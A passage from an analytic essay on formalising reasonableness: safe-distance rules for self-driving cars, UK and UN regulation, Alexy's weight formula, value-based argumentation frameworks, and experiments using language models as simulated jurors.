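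The proof that this works is by induction. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe. Whenever the gap becomes dangerous, the proper response either restores it or stops the car before a collision. Either outcome returns the car to the safe condition the proof started from, so the same argument applies again. The rear car therefore never hits the car in front, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and extends the guarantee to working code.

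The need for a proof also influenced the rules. Many drivers would consider it sensible for the front car to speed up slightly when another car approaches fast from behind. If the rules made this a duty, the front car might also have to brake for a third car at the same moment. To resolve the conflict, a computer would have to consider all the cars together rather than in pairs, which takes much more computing, and the proof would no longer work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this example to show why they chose their definitions so carefully. It is a good engineering reason to leave the duty out, but it would not satisfy a driver who thinks the person in front owed her some help.

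*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving and forbidding aggressive driving. It calls these notions fundamentally social because they depend on what a particular society accepts. It translates the rules into a logic of obligation and permission so that people can work out their consequences. This can reveal that two rules conflict, but it can't show that a society has drawn the line between assertive and aggressive driving in the right place.

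### What other people might do

Formulas like these depend on assumptions about other road users. According to a white paper from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), human drivers make such assumptions too, but they learn them from experience and rarely state them. The IEEE's standard 2846, published in 2022, requires designers of automated cars to consider these assumptions explicitly.

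According to the IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the binding part of the standard is a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in common driving scenarios. These road users include pedestrians, cyclists, and cars with human or automated drivers. The assumptions concern how they move, such as how fast they go or how sharply they brake, and are meant to keep the automated car safe without restricting it unnecessarily. Designers can use the assumptions with RSS or other safety models.

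The standard specifies which assumptions a designer should make but not their numerical values. The IEEE (2024) published separate guidance, numbered 3321, on how to find and validate those values. The IEEE warns that complying with this guidance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

One way to choose the braking values is to record real traffic. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 recorded emergency stops, 9,500 drivers braked at 7 m/s² or less, 9,900 at 8 or less, and all of them at 10 or less. With rear braking of 6 m/s² and the other figures as before, the minimum gap is 34 metres if we assume the car in front brakes at up to 7 m/s², 42 metres for 8 and 53 metres for 10. The recordings show how often each assumption would fail, but someone still has to decide whether a stop that one driver in a hundred makes is reasonably foreseeable. Frequency may not be the right test, because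 a child running out between parked cars is rare on any one street, yet drivers know it can happen.

Regulators have to decide how often an assumption in a safe-distance rule may fail, and whether that limit should be stricter where a failure would mean hitting a pedestrian rather than another vehicle. They also have to decide whether to set the limit as a number at all.

### The careful and competent driver

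British law uses a standard instead of a formula. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

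The UK government asked for evidence between June and September 2025 and published a draft statement for consultation on 17 June 2026. The consultation closes on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft has ten principles, including that vehicles should obey traffic law, respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably, and take special care around people such as children and cyclists. Ministers will have to consider the principles when they decide whether to authorise a vehicle, and must report each year on how the vehicles perform.

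The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the evidence. People mostly described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly. Participants in six public workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous but moderately supported it, and liked it more once they understood that it meant better than the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. This fits Tobia's finding that people usually place what is reasonable between the average and the ideal.

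Some respondents wanted a higher standard because machines do not get tired. The department rejected this partly because nobody had defined or measured what "higher than careful and competent" would mean. This argument is weak because the department had just failed to find a definition of "careful and competent" itself. Its better arguments were that a higher standard could delay vehicles that would save lives and could add to the requirements that manufacturers face under international rules.

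The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large fleet of self-driving vehicles yet, so there would be too little data to tell whether a new model met the target. The department decided to assess behaviour instead, on the theory that a vehicle that behaves like a careful and competent driver will be as safe as one. This seems likely but is not certain, because a machine may make mistakes that no careful human would.

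The draft's sixth principle is that vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, though it does not specify how large an increase would be disproportionate. A fleet that saved many drivers' lives but killed more cyclists could violate this principle even if total deaths fell. Keating made a similar objection to adding up costs and benefits across different people.

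### The United Nations rules

The international rules use almost the same words as the British Act. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted twice because countries belong to two separate agreements, from 1958 and 1998. The United States and China voted under the 1998 agreement.

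The rules under the 1958 agreement are not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), member countries have six months to object. The regulation, provisionally number 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that the UN working group already plans at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029.

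The draft regulation requires an automated system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must demonstrate this through a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than a fixed series of tests. The rules cover systems that let the driver stop watching the road in some situations, as well as more advanced ones.

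Draft guidance on the regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers should explain how they apply it and take account of national differences. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, assess the car's behaviour, or combine several methods, and the guidance does not presume that any one is better. One manufacturer could therefore defend a gap of 83 metres and another 42 metres, and an authority might approve both.

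An earlier and narrower UN rule, Regulation 157 of 2021, came closer to a formula. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation uses two mathematical models, for three types of motorway event, to separate accidents that the car should prevent from those that it could not. Regulators can choose numbers when they want to, as the European Union also did when it decided, in its own approval rules, to set parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use.

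A safety case resembles public argument in that the manufacturer has to give reasons and someone can reject them. But only the company and an approval authority take part, not the pedestrians who bear the risk. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, so one country's authority may decide what counts as careful driving on another's roads. Britain plans to keep its own authorisation test as well, and its tenth principle requires any comparison with human drivers to be representative of British drivers.

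### The case for a formula

A following-distance rule has advantages over the "careful and competent driver" standard. Engineers can check it before the car is sold, and other drivers can know what to expect. After a crash, an investigator can compare the recorded gap with the required one. If the required gap was 42 metres, knowing that someone died does not make that requirement stricter, whereas hindsight made mock jurors judge therapists more harshly.

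Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argued that the alternative, counting accidents, takes too long. They put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving. A car with the same rate would have a 37% chance of driving its first million hours without one, so a clean record over that time proves little. They wanted cars to be a thousand times safer than people. Showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and they would have to restart the count after any change to the software.

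This argument is strong for deaths but weaker for injuries, which are much more common. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles to January 2025. At the fatality rate and average speed of 30 miles an hour that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed, human drivers would have had only about two fatal accidents in that distance. Waymo's figures are therefore useful evidence about injuries but provide very little evidence about deaths.

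Statistics can also reveal problems that a proof does not cover. The RSS proof assumes that the car has measured the gap correctly and that its brakes work as specified. If a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky, the car can follow the formula and still crash. Regulators therefore need both a proof that the rule works and a record of what happens when real cars follow it.

### Letting an ambulance pass

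Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. There is no room to pull over, but nobody is crossing, and the car could let the ambulance through by rolling two metres over the stop line.

The distance formulas in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) neither forbid nor require making way for an ambulance, because they only deal with collisions. The patient in the ambulance has a strong claim on the driver's help, but the formulas do not cover it because the car is not about to hit her. A car could likewise keep every safe distance and never let anyone merge. Reasonable driving involves respecting several claims that other people have on a driver, and RSS formalises only the claim not to be hit.

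The British draft covers more but does not settle the case. Under its first principle, vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide for road users. Under its eighth, they should respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. The eighth principle seems to apply if a police officer waves the car through the red light. But a siren is not clearly an instruction. If it isn't one, the car should stay where it is, because under the Highway Code drivers should make way while complying with all traffic signs.

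Reasonable people disagree about whether an automated car should cross a stop line to let an ambulance pass. Some may think that the patient could die if the ambulance is delayed, and that crossing the line harms nobody. Others may reply that nervous drivers who edge into junctions cause crashes, and that ambulance crews are trained to find another way round. Both sides are trying to take everyone's interests seriously, and better sensors would not resolve their disagreement.

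A programmer could add an exception that lets the car cross a stop line by up to two metres, at walking pace, if it detects a siren behind it and no pedestrian within ten metres. This exception would not cover other unusual cases, such as a traffic light stuck on red or a fallen tree that blocks the only legal lane. A careful human driver can deal with such a case the first time it occurs, but a programmer has to learn about it before adding a rule. Human drivers can also misuse their discretion, for example by treating being late for work as an emergency.

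The two approaches can be combined. A regulator could let cars break certain traffic rules to help an emergency vehicle, but only while they keep a safe distance from everyone else. The formula would still protect the pedestrian at the crossing, and people would decide separately which traffic rules cars may break and for whom. The argument that standards must stay open to revision is especially strong here, because every car with the same software will make the same mistake. One correction can also fix the whole fleet, provided ambulance crews have a way to report the problem.

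The department left explainability out of the draft principles because it thought other parts of the regulatory framework could deal with it better, and the Act does provide for independent investigations of incidents. But an ambulance crew stuck behind a car at a red light needs to know whether the car failed to detect the siren or detected it and obeyed the light. A failure to detect the siren is a fault for the manufacturer to repair, but if the car detected it and still waited, as its designers intended, the crew's complaint is about the rule.

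## Formal models of weighing and exchanging reasons

An ambulance crew who complain about the rule that kept a self-driving car at a red light have to give reasons, and the people who chose the rule can answer with their own. A safe-distance formula does not represent that exchange. Some legal theorists and computer scientists have tried to formalise the reasoning itself, either by grading the considerations on each side or by working out which arguments survive the objections to them. Both methods still involve specification, but they specify how to get from considerations to a verdict and leave people to supply the considerations.

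### Alexy's weight formula

Courts often have to decide whether they may limit one constitutional right to protect another. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, offers a formula for such conflicts. (Alexy is the legal philosopher from whom Habermas borrowed his rules of discourse.) The formula expresses a principle he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure damages one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. The weight of the damaged right is

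(I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

where right 1 is the one the measure limits and right 2 is the one it protects. I₁ is how badly the measure interferes with right 1, and I₂ is how badly right 2 would suffer without the measure. W is each right's importance apart from the case. The right to life, for example, has a higher W than the general freedom to act as one likes. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.

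Alexy grades I and W as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and R as reliable (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). If the result is above 1, right 1 prevails and the measure is unjustified. If it is below 1, the measure is justified. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, which the formula leaves to discretion.

His main example is a dispute over *Titanic*, a German satirical magazine. It had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer", in a running joke that gave people invented birth names, and in a later issue it called him a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf awarded him 12,000 Deutschmarks, and the magazine complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression (4), because they could discourage the magazine from carrying on as before. It thought "born Murderer" did the officer moderate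 harm at most, so the gain from compensating him was moderate (2). If W and R are equal on both sides, they cancel out and free expression has a weight of 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so the officer could not receive damages for that joke.

Alexy admits that people can argue about this grade. If a judge thinks that calling a soldier a murderer does him serious harm, the gain from the award rises from 2 to 4, the result falls to 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and a clear win for the magazine becomes a tie. *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (Alexy, 2003) treats a measure as disproportionate only if it does more serious harm than it prevents, so in a tie the officer would keep his money. The court reached that result for the word "cripple", which it considered a serious humiliation. The winner therefore depends on a difference of one step on a three-step scale, and the formula does not determine which step is correct.

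Alexy also uses the formula in reverse, to infer a judgement that a court has not stated. The same court upheld a ban on cannabis although it called the evidence that the ban was necessary only "maintainable", so R₂ is ½. Even if the danger to public health is serious, the bottom of the fraction is only 4 × ½ = 2. The loss of liberty was certain, so to uphold the ban the court must have considered that loss moderate at most. This is a good use of the formula because it shows anyone who thinks the ban is a serious restriction which judgement to dispute.

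But the inference depends on the scale. If we number the grades 1, 2 and 3, the denominator is at most 3 × ½ = 1.5, and even a moderate restriction would make the ban unconstitutional. Alexy prefers to double the number at each step because he thinks rights should resist interference more and more strongly as it gets worse. On a finer scale of nine steps, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street scores 256 to 1. He also says the numbers only illustrate judgements that nobody can measure precisely, and he warns against very fine scales, since no one could justify calling an interference "seriously slightly moderate". So a court should be wary of the arithmetic when another sensible numbering would reverse the result. A programmer would have to pick one numbering and apply it to everybody.

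### Whether weighing has rational standards

In passages that Alexy quotes, Habermas objected that judges have no rational standards for weighing, so they do it "arbitrarily or unreflectively, according to customary standards and hierarchies". He also feared that weighing would destroy a "fire wall" around rights, because once judges treat a right as one value among others, a strong enough policy reason can outweigh it. And he thought a judgement about competing values can fit a community's way of life more or less well, but cannot be right or wrong.

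Alexy replies that the court in the *Titanic* case gave reasons for its grades, explaining how damages could deter the magazine and why the word "cripple" was humiliating. People can dispute these reasons, but the reasons are not arbitrary. Judges who follow precedent are unreflective only if they never ask whether the precedents are correct. The grades are reasons for the verdict, so the verdict can be justified or mistaken like any other. As for the fire wall, he argues that hardly anything could justify an extreme violation, since a right gains strength faster than the interference with it grows.

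The reply answers the charge of arbitrariness. However, the grading is rational because it rests on ordinary legal argument, which the judges managed without a formula. Alexy accepts that the formula does not justify its own premises. Two judges can argue carefully and still grade "born Murderer" differently, as we would expect from Rawls's burdens of judgement.

His answer about the fire wall is less convincing. Both sides of the fraction use the same scale, so an extreme violation of one person's right ties with an extreme danger to other people, and the measure stands when there is a tie. A court could avoid this by giving the violated right a higher abstract weight, but it would have to decide to do so. Someone who believes the state may never torture anyone, whatever the torture would prevent, cannot express that belief as a grade on a shared scale.

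Another objection is that the two sides have no common measure. *On Apples and Oranges* quotes the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who compared such weighing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Alexy answers that judges compare how much the joke and the damages each matter from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. When judges disagree about that, they are still disagreeing about the correct answer to one question.

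Alexy's coarse scale also helps with Gardner and Macklem's example of the woman choosing between *Casablanca* and tennis. If the two options were tied on a precise scale, a fresh print of the film would break the tie. With only three grades, a small improvement usually leaves an option in the same grade, so the options stay tied. But if the film was already at the top of its grade, the fresh print could move it into the next one and break the tie.

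### Dung: which arguments can stand together

Alexy's formula compares two sides once, after the arguing has finished. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a model of the arguing itself in 1995. His "argumentation framework" contains only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, without their content. Bench-Capon (2003) restates the main definitions in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*.

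The commission dispute between Sibley's A and B can illustrate them. B argues that he should get a share because they agreed to split the money (argument 1). A answers that the agreement does not bind him because B did not do his part (argument 2). B replies that he did his part by finding the customer (argument 3). Argument 2 attacks 1, and 3 attacks 2. Nothing attacks 3, so we accept it. That defeats 2, so we can accept 1 again, which computer scientists call reinstatement.

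For more complicated disputes, Dung asks which sets of arguments a person could hold together. No argument in the set may attack another, and if an argument outside the set attacks a member, some member must attack it back. If we cannot add any more arguments without breaking these conditions, the set is a "preferred extension", roughly a complete and defensible position.

There may be more than one such position. Suppose A claims that he found the customer himself (argument 4). Arguments 3 and 4 now attack each other, and both {1, 3} and {2, 4} are defensible. A "credulous" reasoner accepts anything that appears in at least one defensible position, while a "sceptical" reasoner accepts only what appears in all of them, which here is nothing. If three arguments attack one another in a circle and no others are involved, none of them can be accepted.

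In Dung's framework, as in reasonable discussion but not in Hand's formula, an answer to an objection can restore the original claim. But it accepts any argument that nobody attacks, however poor. If B is too tired or intimidated to mention that he found the customer, argument 2 stands and he loses. The framework therefore still has the problem of unequal debaters unless someone makes sure that the weaker party's replies are added to the set of arguments.

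### Hal's insulin and the ranking of values

In Dung's framework, an attack succeeds whenever the attacking argument stands. Bench-Capon thought this was right for disputes about facts but wrong for many disputes about what to do. For example, two people can agree that equality and enterprise are good, that higher taxes would promote equality and that lower taxes would promote enterprise, and still disagree about whether to raise or lower taxes because they rank the two values differently.

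Following Perelman, Bench-Capon attached a value to each argument and defined an audience by how it ranks the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, use the same rule and link arguments to values through standard patterns of argument. A typical pattern is that someone should do something in certain circumstances because it would promote a certain good.

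Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal scholars Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The question is whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation. The example has four arguments, and each after the first attacks the one before it.

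| Argument | Value | If life comes first | If property comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Hal may use another person's property to save his life | Life | Stands | Stands |
| B. It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights | Property | Stands | Defeated |
| C. If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | Defeated | Stands |
| D. Hal need not pay, because nobody should die for being poor | Life | Stands | Stands |

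If life ranks above property, D defeats C, so B stands. But B promotes only property, so it cannot defeat A. Hal may take the insulin and owes Carla nothing, though he has still infringed her rights. If property ranks above life, D's attack on C fails. C then defeats B, which was A's only attacker, so A stands. Hal may take the insulin, but he must pay for it. D also stands, since a person can agree that nobody should die for being poor without thinking that this cancels a debt.

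Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if it stands under every ranking of the values, as A does. People who rank life and property differently can therefore still agree that Hal may take the insulin. In the model, they disagree only about compensation, and neither view is discarded or averaged with the other. Without values, D would defeat C, and B would survive and defeat A. Hal would then be wrong to take the insulin, even though D was meant to help him.

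The conclusions are less secure than the word "objectively" suggests, because they hold only for a given list of arguments. Suppose someone adds that Hal is endangering Carla's life by using her insulin. This argument attacks A by appealing to the value of life, so it succeeds if life comes first. If property comes first, C defeats it, since a properly compensated Carla is not in danger. Oddly, Hal's plea to save his own life now persuades only people who value property above life.

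Bench-Capon avoids this by adding the fact that Carla has plenty of insulin. He ranks facts above all values, since preferring life to property is a choice but denying a fact is wishful thinking. The added fact defeats the objection that Carla is in danger, so A stands again under both orderings. If nobody knows how much insulin she has, the two factual claims attack each other, and a determined opponent can believe whichever one suits his case.

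Bench-Capon's earlier treatment of the same story, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), reaches a different verdict. He adds that nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's, and draws some of the attacks differently. Hal may then take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it, whether life or property comes first, and his poverty is no defence. Bench-Capon also advises people who want to change a result on which argument in a chain to attack, and whether the attack should appeal to the same value or a different one. This advice is useful to an advocate, but it would also help the owner of an automated system who wanted a particular answer. Bench-Capon does state that his method assumes the parties agree on which arguments to consider and which attack which.

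His model also does not represent how much of a value is at stake. If an audience ranks life above property, an argument that appeals only to property cannot defeat one that appeals to life. This holds whether the danger is near-certain death or a one-in-a-billion risk, and whether the property is a vial of insulin or a town's housing stock. Few people would rank life first in all these cases. Alexy's formula can distinguish a light interference from a serious one, but it has no step in which one party answers the other.

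A designer could split the values more finely, with "grave danger to life" above property and "remote danger to life" below it. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) defines an audience as a complete ranking, with every value placed above or below every other. The number of possible rankings grows from two with two values to 120 with five. Someone would have to choose one of those rankings, or check which conclusions hold under all of them.

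### Reasonable Machines

Bench-Capon's model analyses arguments that people have put forward. The computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and the legal scholar Bertram Lomfeld, both at the Freie Universität Berlin, want machines to offer arguments themselves. *Reasonable Machines* (2020), which they call a research manifesto, asks for autonomous systems that can give and take moral and legal reasons for their decisions.

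Much modern AI consists of networks whose inner workings are hard to follow. Benzmüller and Lomfeld would surround such a network with an "ethico-legal governor". When the network proposes an action, the governor searches for a justification in moral and legal theories that regulators have approved and written in logic. It checks whether the action complies with these theories, controls whether the machine carries it out, and supplies an explanation that people can understand.

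Benzmüller and Lomfeld borrow this division of labour from psychology. On many accounts, people act on quick intuitions and find reasons afterwards, and society can often ignore the original motive as long as both the conduct and the stated reasons meet its standards. They think machines could satisfy us in the same way, without anyone having to see inside the network. As an alternative to logic, they suggest training a second network to produce the reasons. Its workings would be hidden too, but they consider this less of a problem if its reasons consistently meet the required standards.

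For the version in logic, they propose LogiKEy, a framework Benzmüller had developed with other colleagues. Ordinary logic deals with what is true, whereas a deontic logic also deals with what is obligatory. One standard approach treats something as obligatory if it happens in all of the best possible situations. LogiKEy translates such specialised logics into a single, very expressive one called higher-order logic, so one set of tools can work with all of them. Designers can then try out a moral theory, see what it implies and revise it.

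A preference logic can express that one situation is better than another, which is needed when values compete. In another 2020 paper, Benzmüller and Lomfeld worked with David Fuenmayor on encoding a general scheme of legal values in such a logic. In Hal's case, one theory might state that, other things being equal, a situation in which someone survives is better than one in which an owner keeps her property. A second theory could state the opposite. A theorem prover, a program that checks what follows from a set of statements, could then derive what Hal owes under each theory, or find that one of them contradicts itself.

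In 2020 the programme was mostly a plan. It had seven parts, including an overall architecture, a catalogue of legal and moral concepts, tools for communicating with users, and an online workbench for storing and updating the theories. Benzmüller and Lomfeld suggested self-driving cars as a test case. They also wanted to see whether they could use their scheme of values to interpret data from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

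The manifesto answers the question of who sets the standards fairly well. It gives the job to regulators, calls for changes to go through legitimate political processes, and lists public criticism of a machine's decisions among its aims. The idea of justifying decisions afterwards is more troubling. In the case of the ambulance at the red light, the governor could truthfully report that the law required the car to wait. But if that justification is independent of how the network reached its decision, it cannot show the crew whether the car detected the siren, and it would hold even if the car had waited because its microphone was broken.

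A machine that searches for a justification may find one too easily. If the governor can rank life first in one case and property first in the next, it can justify both excusing Hal and charging him. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want to accommodate several ethical traditions, which is sensible in a society that contains them. But unless the governor had to keep to a publicly stated ranking, or at least treat similar cases alike, its reasons would not constrain its decisions much.

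Taking reasons is also harder than giving them. A person who takes a reason may change their decision, or the principle behind it, because of what somebody else has said. The manifesto proposes feeding reasons back into the network's training. But to count as taking Carla's objection seriously, a machine would need to recognise that she had raised a new consideration, and someone with authority would have to decide whether it should change the approved theory.

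### Judgements that survive counter-arguments

Bench-Capon and Benzmüller both rely on somebody else to say which arguments defeat which. Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, leave this to the person whose judgement they want to find. They work on decision analysis, in which an analyst helps a client choose, and they want advice that the client would still endorse after considering all the relevant arguments.

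The model starts with a set of propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and all the arguments that could bear on them. The client decides whether an argument supports a proposition and whether one argument "trumps" another, making it ineffective. These opinions can change with her mood or with what else she has in mind. An argument is *decisive* if, whatever her state of mind, she would never think another argument trumps it. A proposition is *justifiable* if a decisive argument supports it, and *untenable* if, for every argument supporting it, some decisive argument always trumps that argument. Her deliberated judgement consists of all the justifiable propositions.

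Suppose a person expects rain because of the forecast. She then considers that forecasts are often wrong, which trumps that reason, and that they are more often right than wrong, which trumps the objection. A longer argument that includes both points might be decisive, and "it will rain" would then belong to her deliberated judgement even if she had never put the points together. The definition of deliberated judgement also allows for unresolved conflict. If two equally reliable forecasts disagree and she has no other evidence, both "it will rain" and "it will not rain" can be justifiable.

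Nobody can observe a deliberated judgement directly, because the client would have to consider every argument from every state of mind she could be in. The analyst can only ask whether she currently thinks one argument trumps another. If she says yes, the argument trumps the other in at least one of her possible states of mind, but not necessarily in all of them.

Cailloux and Meinard propose modelling the client's reasoning and testing the model with questions she can answer.

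- She agrees that each argument in the model supports the proposition the analyst attached it to.
- If she thinks an objection defeats one of these arguments, the model contains a reply that she agrees defeats the objection.
- If the model leaves a proposition unsupported, it contains an answer to every argument for that proposition, and she accepts the answer.

In the paper's example, a politician wonders whether to propose spending more on biodiversity than on foreign relations. An analyst tells her about a large survey suggesting that voters would support this. One objection is that the survey's measure is very rough. The reply is that people rarely make decisions about biodiversity, so their preferences are rough too and a precise figure would be misleading. A second objection is that "biodiversity" is too abstract to value, and the reply is that abstract ideas influence many people's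 decisions. If the politician accepts the survey as a reason and both replies, the model predicts that the proposal belongs to her deliberated judgement.

Cailloux and Meinard prove that a model which passes these tests is correct, but only under certain conditions. The client may waver over whether an objection works only if some other argument trumps that objection. Whenever she has a decisive reply to an objection, some version of the original argument must include that reply. No argument may face infinitely many objections, and no chain of objections may continue forever or run in circles. The tests must also cover every possible argument, including ones the analyst has never heard of. Cailloux and Meinard call these conditions "quite heroic" and note that even a slight rewording of an objection counts as a new argument.

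They therefore prove a second result with weaker conditions. The analyst needs only a well-behaved set of arguments that covers the topic, meaning that arguments in the set can answer or replace any argument outside it. To check this, he must keep looking for outside arguments, preferably from people who disagree with the client, and see whether any changes her mind in a way the model cannot handle. He should also repeat some questions on another day. If many attempts to refute the model fail, he has good evidence for it but no proof.

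A judgement that survives every counter-argument is better considered than a first reaction. Cailloux and Meinard took the idea partly from Rawls's reflective equilibrium, and they aim to capture one part of it, that an opinion deserves special attention once new arguments no longer change it. But such an opinion need not be reasonable in Rawls's sense. Sibley's A could listen patiently to every argument for sharing the commission, be moved by none of them, and arrive at a stable judgement that he should keep the £1,000. The framework measures arguments by each person's own standards, so nothing in it would make A give weight to B's claim. It also describes one person at a time, so if A and B still disagree after deliberating, someone has to combine their judgements or choose between them.

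### Who supplies the arguments, grades and rankings

If an insurer settled Carla's claim using Bench-Capon's first model of the insulin case, with life ranked first, the result would be that Hal owes her nothing. Carla could dispute the ranking, but she would do better to dispute argument D. In Christie's version, D is that Hal need not pay even if he can afford to, because a poor man would not have to pay. That inference is doubtful, since poverty might excuse only people who are poor. If D does not answer C, the argument that Hal must compensate Carla, the insurer should delete D's attack on C. C would then stand under both orderings, and Hal would have to compensate Carla even with life ranked first.

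Because the arguments are written down, Carla can say exactly what she disputes, whether it is a missing argument, a false fact, a bad inference or the order of the values, and the insurer can immediately work out whether the result would change. Similarly, with Alexy's formula, the officer in the *Titanic* case could point to the grade for "born Murderer" and ask the court to defend it. A model trained to predict people's verdicts does not need a list of arguments, so it may give Carla much less to challenge.

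However, the program cannot determine whether Carla is right about Hal's debt. It included the doubtful step because somebody drew an arrow from D to C, and it will reflect her correction only if somebody deletes that arrow. Habermas argued that people find out what belongs on any fixed list of reasons partly by hearing from those the list affects. The insurer would need staff who can understand Carla's objection and have the authority to change the model, and they would owe her an explanation if they refused.

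## Language models that predict what people call reasonable

An insurer could ask a language model what most people would think Hal owes Carla, instead of listing arguments and ranking values. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. By asking the model, the insurer would be predicting what people call reasonable rather than specifying it.

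### Experiments on simulated people

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tests whether language models judge reasonableness as ordinary people do. Asking them about famous cases would not be enough, because a model trained on textbooks can reproduce Hand's formula without judging a new case as a juror would. Models also tend to give the answer the questioner seems to want, so a model shown two versions of a story side by side may guess which difference is supposed to matter.

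His solution relies on a model keeping no memory between sessions when a programmer connects to it directly. He treats each session as a separate participant, shows it one version of a story, and compares the average answers to different versions. He calls this a silicon randomised controlled trial. In many sessions he also tells the model to play a particular person, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leans Democrat and has an IQ of 102. He counts a model as aligned with people if a change in the story moves its answers in the same direction as theirs, even if by a different amount.

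Arbel repeated three published studies with up to eight models from 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. In the first study, Jaeger's experiment on negligence, participants rated a company on a 21-point scale. They rated it 5.0 points more negligent when most other companies took the precaution than when few did, but only 1.1 points more negligent when the precaution was worth its cost than when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models playing a person produced differences of 9.7 and 4.4 points. Like people, all but one of the models gave custom more weight than cost. On average, however, the models exaggerated both effects, and they exaggerated the effect of cost about fourfold.

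Arbel concludes that the models learned from how people talk about carelessness rather than from textbooks, which put cost first. But the models reacted strongly to cost, as we would expect if textbooks had influenced them too. As another explanation, he suggests that people do care slightly about cost but Jaeger's experiment was too small to detect it. This is possible, although Jaeger's second experiment used much more extreme costs and still found no significant effect.

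The second study, by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, was about consent. A customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. The clerk lies about what the item is in one version, and about whether it earns points in the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the lie mattered to the customer and how strongly they agreed that he had consented.

| Average rating | People | Models |
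|---|---|---|
| How much the lie about the item mattered | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| How much the lie about the points mattered | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| Consent after the lie about the item | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after the lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought it left more of his consent intact. Seven of the eight models reproduced each of these judgments. But relative to the scale's midpoint of 4, people's ratings leaned towards saying that the customer had consented after the lie about the points, while the models' ratings were clearly on the side of saying he had not. A court that relied on the models would learn which kind of lie people consider worse for consent, but it would be wrong about whether people think he consented after the lie about the points.

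In the third study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, a consumer hears and reads that there is no fee, but the fine print allows a charge of $2.99 for each payment. All eight models rated the chance that a court would enforce the fee highest, the consumer's consent lower, and the fee's fairness lowest. Lay people and legally trained participants had both given the same ranking, so it does not show which group's views the models reflect. Five of the eight models were closer overall to the lay people, but a split like that could easily happen by chance. Arbel did not vary the story here, so this part compares averages and is not a randomised trial.

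All three studies appeared in 2020 or 2021, so the models' training data may include accounts of them. Starting a new session prevents a model from comparing its answers, but not from recognising a published experiment, and Arbel accepts that he cannot rule out this leakage. Thousands of sessions with a few models are also very different from thousands of people. Extra sessions give a more precise estimate of a model's average answer, but they cannot bring that average closer to people's answers.

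### A dictionary of lay opinion

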